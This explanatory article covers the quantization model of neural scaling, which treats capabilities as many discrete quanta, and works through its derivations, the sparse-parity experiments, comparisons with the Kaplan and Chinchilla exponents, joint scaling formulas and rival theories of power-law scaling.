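# The quantization model of neural scaling and the idea that capabilities are many small mechanisms

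## What does the quantization model claim, and why was it proposed?

The quantization model of neural scaling is a theory of what changes in a neural network as it grows larger and trains on more data. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues at MIT, 2023) proposed that a network learns a very large number of separate skills and facts, each of which it either has or lacks, and that it learns them roughly in order of how often they help it predict the training data. On this account, a larger network has learned what a smaller one has, plus skills and facts that are needed less often. Michaud and colleagues wanted to explain how the average performance of language models can improve smoothly with scale even though some abilities seem to appear all at once.

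### Loss and scaling laws

A language model receives text as tokens (words or fragments of words) and, at each position, gives a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 1 bit if that probability was one half, 10 bits if it was one in 1,024, and almost zero if the model was nearly certain of the right token. Researchers call the average over a large sample of text the model's loss, and lower is better. Training changes the network's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output, in many small steps, each intended to lower the loss on a batch of text.

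Loss falls as a power law in the number of parameters, the amount of data or the number of training steps, a pattern called a scaling law. In Pythia, a family of openly available language models, Michaud and colleagues found that loss falls as the number of parameters to the power −0.083. Ten times as many parameters therefore cut the loss by only about 17 percent, and the next tenfold increase cuts what remains by another 17 percent. The fit covers six models; a seventh, larger one departed from the curve. Hutter (2021) notes in *Learning Curve Theory* that similar laws hold for images, video and mathematics. Hutter adds that loss cannot reach zero where the data contain real randomness, as text does, so the power law describes only the part of the loss above the lowest achievable value.

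Loss has recently become a candidate measure of overall AI progress. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, which is the exponential of loss. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses the proposal. Pachocki also published figures for 13 OpenAI models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) uses them to calculate that loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's code fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since. Scaling laws relate loss to scale, not time, so a faster fall per year does not by itself contradict them.

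### Abilities that seem to arrive suddenly

Particular abilities can behave quite differently from the average. A model of one size may fail nearly every multi-digit addition problem while a somewhat larger one gets most of them right. Researchers call such abilities emergent, though they dispute how much of the jump comes from how testers score the answers.

Some sudden changes are visible inside the network. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study a network's parameters and internal activity to try to work out which computations produce its output. They use "mechanism" to mean a part of the computation that does an identifiable job, and they call it a circuit when they can describe it as a set of connected components.

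The induction mechanism, which copies patterns from earlier in the text, is a well-studied example. Language models are mostly transformers, networks built in layers, whose attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) described a circuit of two such heads in different layers. The first head marks each token with the identity of the token before it. The second, the induction head, uses these marks to find where the current token occurred earlier, and raises the probability of the token that followed it there. For example, a novel may already have mentioned the name "Dursley", which the model receives as the pieces "D", "urs" and "ley". When "D" appears again, the circuit raises the probability of "urs". The same rule works on random strings that did not appear in the training data, so the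 circuit is a small algorithm rather than a table of memorised phrases.

This circuit is a good example because it forms within a narrow window of training. In models with more than one layer, Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads appear between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. They measured how much a model gains from earlier context by taking the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a passage. That gain rose in the same window from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) and then stayed level. One-layer models, which normally cannot build the circuit, showed no such jump until the team changed their architecture so that one layer was enough. In small models, removing the induction heads greatly reduced the gain from context. The evidence for large models is weaker because it is mostly correlational and some of it rests on only 15 snapshots of a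 training run.

*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) later found that the number of passages in each training step and the length of each passage predict when induction heads appear. Model size, from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, made no significant difference.

The formation of induction heads is unusual in that it appears as a bump in the overall loss curve, because copying helps with an enormous number of tokens. Most abilities that interest people help with very few, and Olsson and colleagues remark that the emergence of arithmetic "would be microscopic on the loss curve". Suppose a skill matters for one token in 100,000 and saves 5 bits each time. Learning it suddenly would lower the average loss by only 0.00005 bits, too little to see on the loss curve, even though a test made up entirely of such tokens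 would show a dramatic jump. The quantization model extends this idea to the whole smooth curve, which may consist entirely of jumps too small to see.

### Quanta and the three hypotheses

In a talk also called *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud (2023) asked how scaling changes what neural networks learn. A larger network might do everything slightly better, do things in an entirely new way, or do what the smaller one does plus some additional things. The quantization model is a precise version of the third answer.

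The model's unit is the quantum (plural quanta), which Michaud and colleagues define as an indivisible computational module that retrieves a fact, carries out an algorithm or supplies some other basic skill. They took the word from Max Planck's 1900 assumption that energy comes in discrete packets. This use is unrelated to "quantization" in engineering, which means storing a network's parameters at lower precision. They then make three conjectures, which they describe as informal.

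QH1 is the hypothesis that many natural prediction problems break down into a list of discrete skills and pieces of knowledge, called quanta, each of which a network has either fully learned or not learned at all. One can then describe a network by a string of ones and zeros, with a one for every quantum it has learned. Under this hypothesis, that string alone determines the network's loss.

According to QH2, a network trained as well as possible learns quanta in order of usefulness, from those that lower the loss most to those that lower it least. This ranked list is called the Q Sequence. The claim is strong because it reduces the long string of ones and zeros to a single number *n*, the count of quanta learned so far. Two optimally trained networks with equal loss would have learned the same quanta, and a larger network would have learned everything a smaller one has. A quantum's usefulness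 depends on both how often it helps and how much it helps each time. In the simplest version of the model, every quantum lowers the loss by the same amount when it is used, so frequency alone determines the order.

QH3 concerns the data. A quantum's use frequency is the fraction of tokens on which it improves the prediction. Michaud and colleagues suppose that use frequencies follow a power law, in which the quantum at rank *k* has a use frequency proportional to *k*<sup>−(α+1)</sup>, where α is positive. Word frequencies in ordinary text follow a similar pattern, known as Zipf's law. If α is 0.083, the value that the Pythia measurements imply, the hundredth quantum is used about 1/150 as often as the first. The distribution has a long tail. If the list of quanta is endless, as the model assumes, quanta beyond the thousandth account for more than half of all use.

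These three conjectures, with a few simplifying assumptions, imply that loss falls as a power law in *n*, so all-or-nothing learning produces a smooth scaling law. Michaud and colleagues also suggested that understanding a network would reduce to listing its quanta, and that one could forecast a new capability by estimating how often it would help predict the training text.

The definition of a quantum conflates a piece of machinery inside a network with a piece of knowledge that any network needs to predict text well. Two networks might implement the same knowledge with different machinery, or one network might implement it several times. For example, *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) reports 13 to 15 induction heads in ordinary models of 1.7 billion parameters, all doing versions of one job, and it is unclear from the definition whether they count as one quantum or more than a dozen.

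### Where the idea came from

Michaud and colleagues call Hutter's theory arguably the closest earlier work. Hutter wanted to explain why real networks improve more slowly with data than standard statistical arguments predict. For models with a fixed, finite number of parameters, those arguments typically give an error that falls as the number of examples to the power −1/2 or −1. Hutter concluded that an explanation needs data of unlimited complexity, and built the simplest learner that could handle such data. Each example contains one feature from an infinite list, and the feature determines the right answer. The learner stores every feature it sees with its answer, so it makes an error exactly when a feature is new.

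If feature *i* appears with probability θ<sub>*i*</sub>, the expected error after *n* examples is the sum over all features of θ<sub>*i*</sub>(1 − θ<sub>*i*</sub>)<sup>*n*</sup>. Each term is the chance that the feature appears now multiplied by the chance that it appeared in none of the earlier examples. When the probabilities follow Zipf's law with exponent α + 1, this sum falls as *n*<sup>−α/(α+1)</sup>. Other distributions give different curves, such as an exponential fall in error when there are finitely many equally common features. The slow power law in Hutter's model therefore comes from the data, since the learner only memorises. Michaud and colleagues kept the idea that the data produces the power law, but changed the learner. In their model, a quantum can be an algorithm as well as a fact, learning it takes many examples instead of one, and either the number of parameters or the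 amount of data can limit learning.

The idea of circuits, which is absent from Hutter's paper, came from interpretability research, in particular Nanda and Lieberum's *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (2022). They trained small transformers on toy tasks such as five-digit addition and saw phase changes, in which performance stays poor for a while, improves rapidly and then levels off. In one task the network had to learn ten separate rules, and each had its own phase change. They then suggested, labelling it as speculation, that the loss curve of a large model "is actually the sum of many tiny phase changes", and that scaling laws might follow from the statistics of how circuits are distributed. QH3 can be read as a proposal for what those statistics are.

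Nanda and Lieberum also proposed that circuits form abruptly because their parts are of little use without one another. An induction head, for example, achieves nothing until another head supplies information about previous tokens, so training at first pushes only weakly towards either head. As one part improves, improving the other becomes more useful, and progress accelerates. This is a good reason to expect circuits to form quickly, but a weaker reason to expect QH1 to be literally true, because the acceleration is continuous. Nanda and Lieberum saw the circuit for one toy task develop smoothly during training, and *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) developed a research method based on looking for gradual change beneath apparent jumps. The all-or-nothing quantum is best treated as an idealisation of a fast but continuous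 process.

An older precursor is *The Society of Mind* (1986), in which Marvin Minsky argued that a mind consists of many small "agents", each mindless by itself. Michaud and colleagues mention the resemblance at the end of their paper, more as an analogy than a premise. Minsky thought intelligence came from the particular ways in which agents join together, whereas each quantum in the 2023 model lowers the loss independently of the others. Michaud and colleagues list this independence among the model's limitations and suggest that a hierarchy, with some quanta depending on others, might be more realistic.

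### What a test of "arithmetic" measures

People who evaluate language models usually ask about abilities much broader than a quantum, such as arithmetic or reasoning. These abilities are capability constructs, which testers can't observe directly but infer from scores and use to explain or predict other behaviour. For example, if a model gets 96 percent of 500 sums right, a tester might infer that it has strong arithmetic ability and expect it to handle an invoice.

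Michaud and colleagues use the prompt "2534 + 7261 =" to show that predicting text can require arithmetic, since memorising the answers to all sums of that size would be far too inefficient. But this sum involves no carrying, so a model that had learned to add column by column but not to carry would still correctly answer 9795. It would fail on 2534 + 7268, which requires carrying. If carrying is a quantum of its own, "arithmetic ability" refers to a collection of quanta, and a model's score depends on which of them the test requires.

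Broader measures raise the same issue. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into its Capabilities Index, which it describes as an aggregate measure of language model capability. Loss is not a reliable substitute for such a score. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had roughly the same loss after pretraining (the initial phase, in which a model learns to predict text) but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later phase that rewards a model for successful answers. The quantization model was not designed to cover that phase.

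None of this rules out a broad ability that depends mainly on one mechanism. Olsson and colleagues suggested that, even in large models, induction heads and their close relatives might account for most in-context learning, which is the gain a model gets from earlier text. Such cases look exceptional under the quantization model, in which most of what a network knows lies in a long tail of rarely used pieces. But the three hypotheses do not specify how the pieces are divided among the abilities that people have names for. If the model is right, could one mechanism still explain most of an ability as broad as arithmetic or reasoning? And if none does, is it a mistake to treat that ability as one thing that a test can measure?

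## How can all-or-nothing learning add up to a smooth scaling law?

Deriving a scaling law from the three hypotheses requires one sum and several assumptions, some of which hold up poorly when researchers test them.

### From use frequencies to loss

Under QH3, the quantum at rank *k* has the use frequency

*p*<sub>*k*</sub> = *k*<sup>−(α+1)</sup> / ζ(α+1)

where ζ(α+1) is the sum of *k*<sup>−(α+1)</sup> over all ranks, so that the frequencies add up to 1. This form assumes that each token depends on a single quantum. Michaud and colleagues call such tokens monogenic, by analogy with conditions such as cystic fibrosis that depend on one gene. The assumption is stricter than the result requires. If several quanta helped with the same token and their savings simply added up, the average loss would still be a sum over quanta.

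With equal gains per use, a token has loss *b* if the network lacks the quantum it depends on, and a lower loss *a* if the network has it. The average loss of a network with the first *n* quanta is therefore *a*, plus an extra *b* − *a* for the share of tokens whose quanta it lacks:

*L*<sub>*n*</sub> = *a* + (*b* − *a*)(*p*<sub>*n*+1</sub> + *p*<sub>*n*+2</sub> + …)

For large *n*, the sum in the second bracket is close to the area under the frequency curve from *n* onwards, which is *n*<sup>−α</sup> / (αζ(α+1)). This gives

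*L*<sub>*n*</sub> ≈ *a* + [(*b* − *a*) / (αζ(α+1))] × *n*<sup>−α</sup>

So the loss is a floor, *a*, plus a reducible part that falls as *n*<sup>−α</sup>. Summing the tail lowers the exponent by one, which is why the exponent of the use frequencies is written as α + 1.

If α is 0.083, the value from the Pythia models, a network with 1,000 quanta lacks the quantum it needs on 54 percent of tokens, and a network with a million quanta lacks it on 30 percent. Adding one quantum to a network with *n* quanta removes about α/*n* of the reducible loss. For the network with 1,000 quanta, that is one part in 12,000, which is too small a step to see in the average loss.

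The model doesn't require equal gains. Suppose that a network without the right quantum can only guess a token from its overall frequency. Rare tokens then start with a higher loss, so learning their quanta saves more. Michaud and colleagues show that the reducible loss in this case contains an additional term, *n*<sup>−α</sup> multiplied by the logarithm of *n*, so the curve is only approximately a power law. A steady trend in the gains would have a larger effect. If the gain per use fell with rank as *k*<sup>−δ</sup>, the loss would fall with exponent α + δ instead of α. A loss curve therefore measures how fast frequency multiplied by gain declines, and it reveals the frequencies alone only if the gains are roughly equal.

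### From quanta to parameters, data and steps

We can't measure *n* directly in a real network, so to make a testable prediction we have to relate it to something we can measure. Michaud and colleagues relate it to the number of parameters by assuming that every quantum takes up the same number, *C*. A network with *N* parameters then has room for about *N*/*C* quanta, and its reducible loss falls as *N*<sup>−α</sup> if data is plentiful. The exponent would be smaller than α if rarer quanta needed more parameters than common ones.

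For data, they assume that a network learns a quantum only if the training set contains at least τ examples that use it. A set of *D* examples contains about *D* × *p*<sub>*k*</sub> examples of quantum *k*, so the network learns the quanta up to the *n* for which *D* × *p*<sub>*n*</sub> = τ. Since *p*<sub>*n*</sub> falls as *n*<sup>−(α+1)</sup>, the number of quanta learned grows as (*D*/τ)<sup>1/(α+1)</sup>, and the reducible loss falls as *D*<sup>−α/(α+1)</sup>. Hutter found the same exponent for a learner that needs only one example of each feature. A threshold far above one doesn't change the exponent, but it makes the curve less erratic because chance has less effect on whether a rare quantum reaches the threshold.

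When a network sees each example only once, more data also means more training steps, and the number of steps may be what limits learning. If training pushes the network towards each quantum with a strength proportional to how often that quantum is useful, then learning quantum *k* takes a number of steps proportional to 1/*p*<sub>*k*</sub>, and the same algebra gives the same exponent, α/(α+1).

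Increasing the data therefore adds fewer quanta than increasing the parameters by the same factor. If α is 0.4, ten times as many parameters bring ten times as many quanta, but ten times as much data brings only 5.2 times as many, because each further quantum is rarer and needs a larger training set to appear often enough to be learned. If the loss falls with exponent α<sub>N</sub> in parameters, it must fall with exponent α<sub>N</sub>/(1 + α<sub>N</sub>) in data, which is always smaller.

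### A dataset with known quanta

To test whether real training can behave this way, Michaud and colleagues built a dataset called multitask sparse parity, whose quanta they knew in advance. Each input is a string of 600 bits. The first 500 are control bits. Only one of them is on, and its position selects one of 500 subtasks. The last 100 are random task bits. Each subtask has its own fixed set of three task bits, and the right answer is whether the number of ones among them is odd or even. Parity suits the purpose because a network that uses only two of the three bits can do no better than guess, which gives a loss of 1 bit.

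The subtasks appear with frequencies proportional to *k*<sup>−1.4</sup>, so α is 0.4. The most common subtask makes up about a third of the examples and the rarest about one in 17,000. Michaud and colleagues trained networks with a single hidden layer, varying the layer's width from 10 to 500 neurons and the training set from 10,000 to 5 million examples. They also tracked individual runs over 200,000 steps.

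The mean loss fell smoothly, roughly as a power law, with width, data and steps. But during training, the loss on each subtask stayed on a plateau and then dropped rapidly, at a different time for each one. Each subtask also had a rough threshold of width or data below which networks failed to learn it and above which they succeeded. Networks learned the subtasks approximately in order of frequency. The pattern was noisier for width than for data, perhaps because a network's random starting values influence which subtasks it learns.

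The experiment shows that ordinary training can follow something close to the order in QH2, and that many sudden changes can produce a smooth average in a real network as well as in theory. It cannot show that text has the same structure, because Michaud and colleagues designed this dataset to satisfy QH1 and QH3.

The measured exponents often differ from the theory's predictions. With α at 0.4, the predicted exponent for steps is 0.29, but the measured one was about 0.45. Michaud and colleagues attribute the difference to rare subtasks, which the networks learned sooner than expected: the number of steps needed to learn a subtask grew as *p*<sub>*k*</sub><sup>−0.81</sup> instead of *p*<sub>*k*</sub><sup>−1</sup>. But putting 0.81 into the derivation raises the prediction only to 0.35, so this explains only part of the difference. The finite list of subtasks may account for some of the rest.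 The theory assumes an endless list, but the loss must approach zero as a network learns the last of the 500 subtasks, which bends the curve downwards.

For other values of α, the parameter exponent was below α when α was small and above it when α was large. The data exponent was well above the prediction at small α. In the data experiments, Michaud and colleagues had recorded the loss when it was lowest on fresh examples, before the networks had finished learning subtasks. When they also counted the subtasks each network learned later, the total grew with the training set about as fast as the theory predicts. The number of quanta can thus follow the theory even when the loss exponent does not, because the exponent also depends on how training proceeds and when it stops.

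### Do published exponents obey the relation?

The use frequencies of quanta in real text are unknown, but anyone can check the predicted relation between the parameter and data exponents. Two large studies of language models supply the usual figures. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* in 2020. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind followed in 2022 with a study of more than 400 models, which they used to plan a larger model called Chinchilla. They fitted the formula

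*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*<sup>α<sub>N</sub></sup> + *B*/*D*<sup>α<sub>D</sub></sup>

in which *E* is the floor, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens.

The Chinchilla fit contained an error. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart and fitted the same formula again. The new constants described the points much better than the original ones. Hoffmann's team confirmed that their software had stopped searching before it reached the best fit because it averaged the errors over data points instead of summing them.

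| Source of the exponents | Parameter exponent | Data exponent the quantization model predicts | Measured data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.076 | 0.071 | 0.095 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.37 |

Only the original Chinchilla fit puts the data exponent below the parameter exponent, as the model requires, and that fit has a known error. Before the correction, Michaud and colleagues compared exponents from several studies and judged them too messy to support or contradict the model. The corrected figures are harder to reconcile with it. The new data exponent exceeds the prediction by 0.11, about five times its standard error, and is close enough to the parameter exponent that the two may well be equal, as they are in some rival theories of scaling.

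For the Pythia models, the prediction is off in the other direction. Their parameter exponent of 0.083 implies an exponent of 0.077 for training steps, but Michaud and colleagues measured values between 0.037 and 0.06.

All these comparisons are sensitive to the floor. Kaplan and colleagues fitted a pure power law, which falls towards zero, while the Chinchilla formula has a large constant term. A LessWrong post, *a quick note on ai scaling asymptotes*, observes that the two laws behave similarly over a certain range and very differently beyond it. Where the reducible part is a quarter of the total loss and falls with exponent 0.34, the total falls with an exponent of only 0.085. Differences in method also matter. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* attributes much of a related disagreement, over how to divide computing power between parameters and data, to Kaplan's team having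 studied small models and left out embedding parameters, which represent individual tokens.

The value of α for language is therefore uncertain by a factor of about four. In this model, halving the reducible loss takes about seven times as many quanta if α is 0.35, and more than 4,000 times as many if α is 0.083.

### When parameters and data are both limited

Each exponent applies when only one resource is limited. When parameters and data are both limited, the original model assumes that the lower limit determines how many quanta the network learns. If the network has enough parameters for 1,000 quanta but only enough data to learn 800, it learns 800, and adding parameters doesn't help. Michaud and colleagues list this among the model's limitations. In practice, larger networks learn more from the same data, so a developer can compensate for a shortage of either resource by adding more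 of the other.

The Chinchilla formula errs in the opposite direction by adding a loss from too few parameters to a loss from too little data, as if each shortage deprived the network of different quanta. Under the quantization model, both shortages keep the network from learning the same rare quanta at the end of its list, so adding the two losses counts some of them twice. The formula also implies that a given increase in data lowers the loss of a small model and a large one by the same amount.

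Michaud's essay *On neural scaling and the quanta hypothesis* (January 2026) suggests a joint formula that avoids both faults. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, write it as

*L*(*N*, *U*) = *E* + (*A*/*N* + *B*/*U*<sup>1/(1+α)</sup>)<sup>α</sup>

where *U* is the number of unique training tokens, so that repeating a text adds nothing to it. The expression in brackets is proportional to 1/*n*, and it comes from adding the reciprocals of the two limits. If parameters and data would each allow 1,000 quanta, the network learns 500. If the data would allow 100,000, it learns 990, close to the limit that the parameters set. With an unlimited supply of one resource, the formula gives back the exponents of the original model. Adding reciprocals is a convenient way to blend the two limits, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the theory does not single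 it out.

Xu and colleagues tested the quanta formula in conditions where both limits matter. Their main set of runs covers five model sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and four amounts of unique text, from 100 million to 400 million tokens, with many passes over each text. Extra text helped larger models more, a pattern the Chinchilla formula cannot reproduce. Over the 20 runs, the Chinchilla formula had a root-mean-square error of 0.027 nats, compared with 0.013 for the quanta formula, which has one fewer adjustable constant. When they fitted both formulas to the three smaller amounts of text and predicted the losses at 400 million tokens, the errors were 0.031 for Chinchilla and 0.015 for the quanta formula.

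A generalisation that they call SoftQ did better still. It adds a constant, ρ, that sets how sharply the network switches from one limit to the other:

*L*(*N*, *U*) = *E* + (*A*/*N*<sup>ρ</sup> + *B*/*U*<sup>ρ/(1+α)</sup>)<sup>α/ρ</sup>

When ρ is 1, this is Michaud's formula, and a very large ρ gives the original rule, in which the lower limit decides. SoftQ's typical error was 0.008 over all the runs and 0.006 on the predictions for 400 million tokens. The joint law that Kaplan and colleagues used in 2020 also coupled parameters and data, but did not rely on quanta. SoftQ has the same form as that law if ρ equals 1 + α, apart from the floor and the fixed relation between the exponents.

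The fitted constants are less reassuring than the errors. On these 20 runs, the quanta formula gives an α of 0.135 and a floor of 0.23 nats per token, which would make ordinary web text almost perfectly predictable. On another research group's runs, the same formula gives an α of 0.50 and a floor of 2.32. In the SoftQ fits, ρ is 0.80 for one set and 1.45 for the other, so it's unclear whether the transition is softer or sharper than in Michaud's formula. These experiments give good reason to prefer a joint law to an additive one, at least when text is scarce, but they leave the value of α uncertain.

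Larger experiments at Meta support the coupling as well. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, fitted

*L*(*N*, *D*) = (*A*/*N*<sup>*r*</sup> + *B*/*D*<sup>*s*</sup>)<sup>*q*</sup> + *E*

with all three exponents free, to one set of 404 training runs and another of 134. Setting *q* to 1 turns this into the Chinchilla formula. On the smaller set, the coupled law predicted the loss of still larger models with an average error of 0.7 percent, against 5.2 percent for Chinchilla. On the bigger set the corresponding errors were 2.3 and 2.5 percent, hardly a difference, although the coupled law was clearly better at predicting an increase in parameters or data alone.

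Before choosing any formula, Videau and colleagues also estimated the slope of the loss directly from the 404 runs. They found that increasing parameters and data together lowers the loss by more than the two separate increases combined, as Michaud's formula implies. But the benefits of extra parameters and extra data faded at about the same rate, which corresponds to an exponent of roughly 0.3 for each. With a parameter exponent of 0.3, the quantization model requires a data exponent of 0.23. The measurement is rough and covers a limited range, but the corrected Chinchilla fit also gives two roughly equal exponents. The evidence therefore supports the model's coupling of parameters and data but counts against the relation it requires between their exponents. The coupling requires only that parameters and data both feed into some common quantity, so evidence for it is not evidence that the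 quantity is a count of discrete skills.

### Quanta that a network never learns

Even a perfect power law would leave open which quanta a network has learned. Michaud's 2026 essay considers a network that never learns one quantum in every *M*, however large it grows. Suppose that it misses ranks *M*, 2*M*, 3*M* and so on, and learns all the others in order. Because *p*<sub>*jM*</sub> equals *M*<sup>−(α+1)</sup> times *p*<sub>*j*</sub>, and the frequencies *p*<sub>*j*</sub> add up to 1, the missing quanta have a combined use frequency of exactly

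*p*<sub>*M*</sub> + *p*<sub>2*M*</sub> + *p*<sub>3*M*</sub> + … = *M*<sup>−(α+1)</sup>

The tokens that depend on them keep the higher loss *b* for ever, so the floor rises from *a* to *a* + (*b* − *a*)*M*<sup>−(α+1)</sup>. Of the quanta beyond the rank *n* that the network has reached, it can still learn a proportion 1 − 1/*M*. The part of the loss that further scaling can remove is therefore

(1 − 1/*M*) × [(*b* − *a*) / (αζ(α+1))] × *n*<sup>−α</sup>

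This is the original expression multiplied by a constant, so the exponent is still α. The same holds if the gaps fall at random, as long as they are equally common at every rank. If they became more common further down the list, the shape of the curve could change.

Nobody knows how low the floor should be, so a higher floor would not reveal the gaps. The floor is estimated from the curve, and it combines the randomness of text with anything the network cannot learn. Suppose α is 0.35 and each quantum saves 2 nats when it is used. A network that misses every tenth quantum then has a floor 0.09 nats higher than a network that misses none. Correcting the Chinchilla fit raised the estimated floor by more than that, from 1.69 to 1.82, for largely the same training runs.

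Such gaps can include common skills. The network in this example lacks the tenth most useful quantum, which more than 1% of tokens require. Its loss would keep falling with the expected exponent, so a researcher would discover the gap only by testing that skill or by looking separately at the tokens that depend on it.

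## Do language models learn in separate pieces or gradually?

A power law in the loss is weak evidence for quanta, because theories without quanta also predict a power law. In some of those theories, learning is gradual throughout.

### Other explanations of the power law

One alternative theory treats learning as approximation. A network's inputs may lie close to a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the raw data. In *Scaling Laws from the Data Manifold Dimension* (2022), Sharma and Kaplan suppose that a network with *N* parameters divides this surface into a number of regions proportional to *N* and fits a simple function in each. If the surface has *d* dimensions, the width of each region is proportional to *N*<sup>−1/*d*</sup>. A linear function has an error proportional to the square of that width, and the reducible loss is proportional to the square of the error,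 so the loss falls as *N*<sup>−4/*d*</sup>. An exponent of 0.083 would correspond to about 48 dimensions, and 0.35 to about 11. Under this theory, a larger network becomes slightly more accurate on all inputs, without suddenly acquiring a skill.

Kernel theories are closer to the quantization model. A kernel method makes predictions by combining a fixed set of features, and very wide networks behave like kernel methods under some conditions. These theories split the function to be learned into components, each with an eigenvalue that determines how quickly the method learns it. In 2020, Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan worked out how the error divides among these components, and Bahri and colleagues later related scaling exponents to power laws in the eigenvalues. If the components' contributions to the error fall with rank as *k*<sup>−(1+*a*)</sup>, and *D* examples are enough to learn roughly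 the first *D* components, then the remaining error falls as *D*<sup>−*a*</sup>. The quantization model uses the same kind of sum over quanta. But the error in each component shrinks smoothly as data accumulate, and a component generally affects predictions on all inputs, whereas a quantum matters for a few tokens. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language*, object that theories with fixed features are a limited guide to language models, which learn their features during training.

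These theories, like the quantization model, trace the power law to the data. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, trace it to how a network stores information. A language model represents each token as a list of *m* numbers, where *m* is the model's width. It has to represent many more features than *m*, so it gives them overlapping directions, which is called superposition. The overlaps cause errors. Two random directions in *m* dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/*m*, and the resulting loss also falls roughly as 1/*m*. Liu, Liu and Gore found power laws of this kind for a wide range of data structures, so the features need not follow a power law.

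Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, add two more laws. They argue that the loss due to limited depth falls as one over the number of layers, because many layers do similar work and their errors average out. The loss due to limited training falls as training time to the power −1/3. If width and depth grow in proportion, each grows as the cube root of the number of parameters, so the parameter exponent is also 1/3. The data exponent is 1/3 too when a network sees each example only once. Equal exponents fit the corrected Chinchilla figures better than the quantization model's unequal ones. Michaud's team had fitted a parameter exponent of 0.083 to models from the Pythia family, but Liu and Gore find the Pythia losses consistent with their own laws after subtracting a floor. They acknowledge that the Pythia models cover too small a range of widths and depths to be conclusive.

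Cagnetta and colleagues derive the data exponent from two measurable properties of text. The first is how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens with distance, which they model as *n*<sup>−β</sup> for tokens *n* apart. In a training set of *P* tokens, chance produces apparent correlations of about *P*<sup>−1/2</sup>, so a network can detect real ones only up to a distance of about *P*<sup>1/(2β)</sup>. The second is how much uncertainty about the next token remains given the previous *n* tokens. The part that more context would remove falls as *n*<sup>−γ</sup>. Substituting the greatest detectable distance for *n* gives a reducible loss that falls as *P*<sup>−γ/(2β)</sup>.

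This formula closely matched the measured exponents for models trained on machine-written short stories and on Wikipedia articles. The team adjusted no constant to fit the scaling curve, but they needed trained models to estimate γ because counting how often long contexts occur is infeasible. Liu and Gore put the predicted exponents at 0.14 to 0.19 and suggest that they apply only to early training, after which the loss falls more steeply. In Cagnetta's theory, more data lets a network use more distant context, but the theory leaves open whether the network learns to do so gradually or in pieces.

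Quanta remain a possible source of scaling laws. Cagnetta and colleagues cite proofs that quanta produce power laws in special settings, including the multitask sparse parity dataset. They also cite an experiment by Barkeshli and colleagues in which a power law appeared even though the data, random walks on graphs, contained no explicit one. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), Simon, Kunin and colleagues, including Michaud, write that they "still do not know" why loss follows a power law or what determines the exponent.

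### Losses on individual tokens

The theories differ more in what they imply for a single token. In the simplest version of the quantization model, the loss on a token stays at one value as models get larger and then drops to another. If learning is gradual, the loss should decline a little with each increase in size.

Michaud and colleagues looked for such drops in Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion non-embedding parameters. They recorded each model's loss on each of about 10 million held-out tokens. Losses close to zero were by far the most common, and larger models achieved them on more tokens. Most of the average loss came from tokens with losses of roughly 5 to 10 bits. Unlike the losses in sparse parity, these losses did not form two clusters, so the simplest version of the quantization model is wrong for text.

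The loss on some tokens dropped at one particular model size, but more typically it improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues explain this by calling most tokens polygenic, meaning that several quanta help to predict them. For example, predicting the next word of a French contract may draw on both French grammar and legal vocabulary, which models may learn at different sizes. With enough quanta per token, the token's loss curve looks smooth.

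This explanation is hard to test because the number of quanta per token can be chosen to fit the data, and any steadily falling curve can be written as a sum of steps. Michaud and colleagues called the assumption that everything models learn is discrete "probably our riskiest", and acknowledged that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation. In the 2026 essay, Michaud worries that polygenic tokens are an epicycle, like the extra circles ancient astronomers added to their models of planetary motion to fit the observations.

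The abrupt curves are also less clear than they look. The seven model sizes cover a 340-fold range, so neighbouring sizes differ by a factor of about 2.6 on average, and an improvement that is gradual within that gap looks like a jump. Chance can also produce jumps, because each training run starts from a random seed that sets things such as the parameters' starting values and the order of the data. Among 10 million tokens, some will show a large drop in loss just because one run did better on them than another. Michaud and colleagues recognised that they would need several runs at each size to rule this out.

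Michaud later compared several versions of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, each trained from a different seed. Many of the apparent jumps depended on the seed, so an abrupt jump in a single series of models is poor evidence that the models have become large enough to learn a particular quantum.

Loss that varies with the random seed does not by itself show that learning is gradual. Suppose the loss on a token varies between 2 and 6 bits across seeds. If the values are spread evenly over that range, the variation is probably ordinary noise. If nearly all of them are close to either 2 or 6, some runs seem to have learned something that others missed. Distinguishing these cases requires training the same model many times with different seeds.

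### Does the choice of metric create the jumps?

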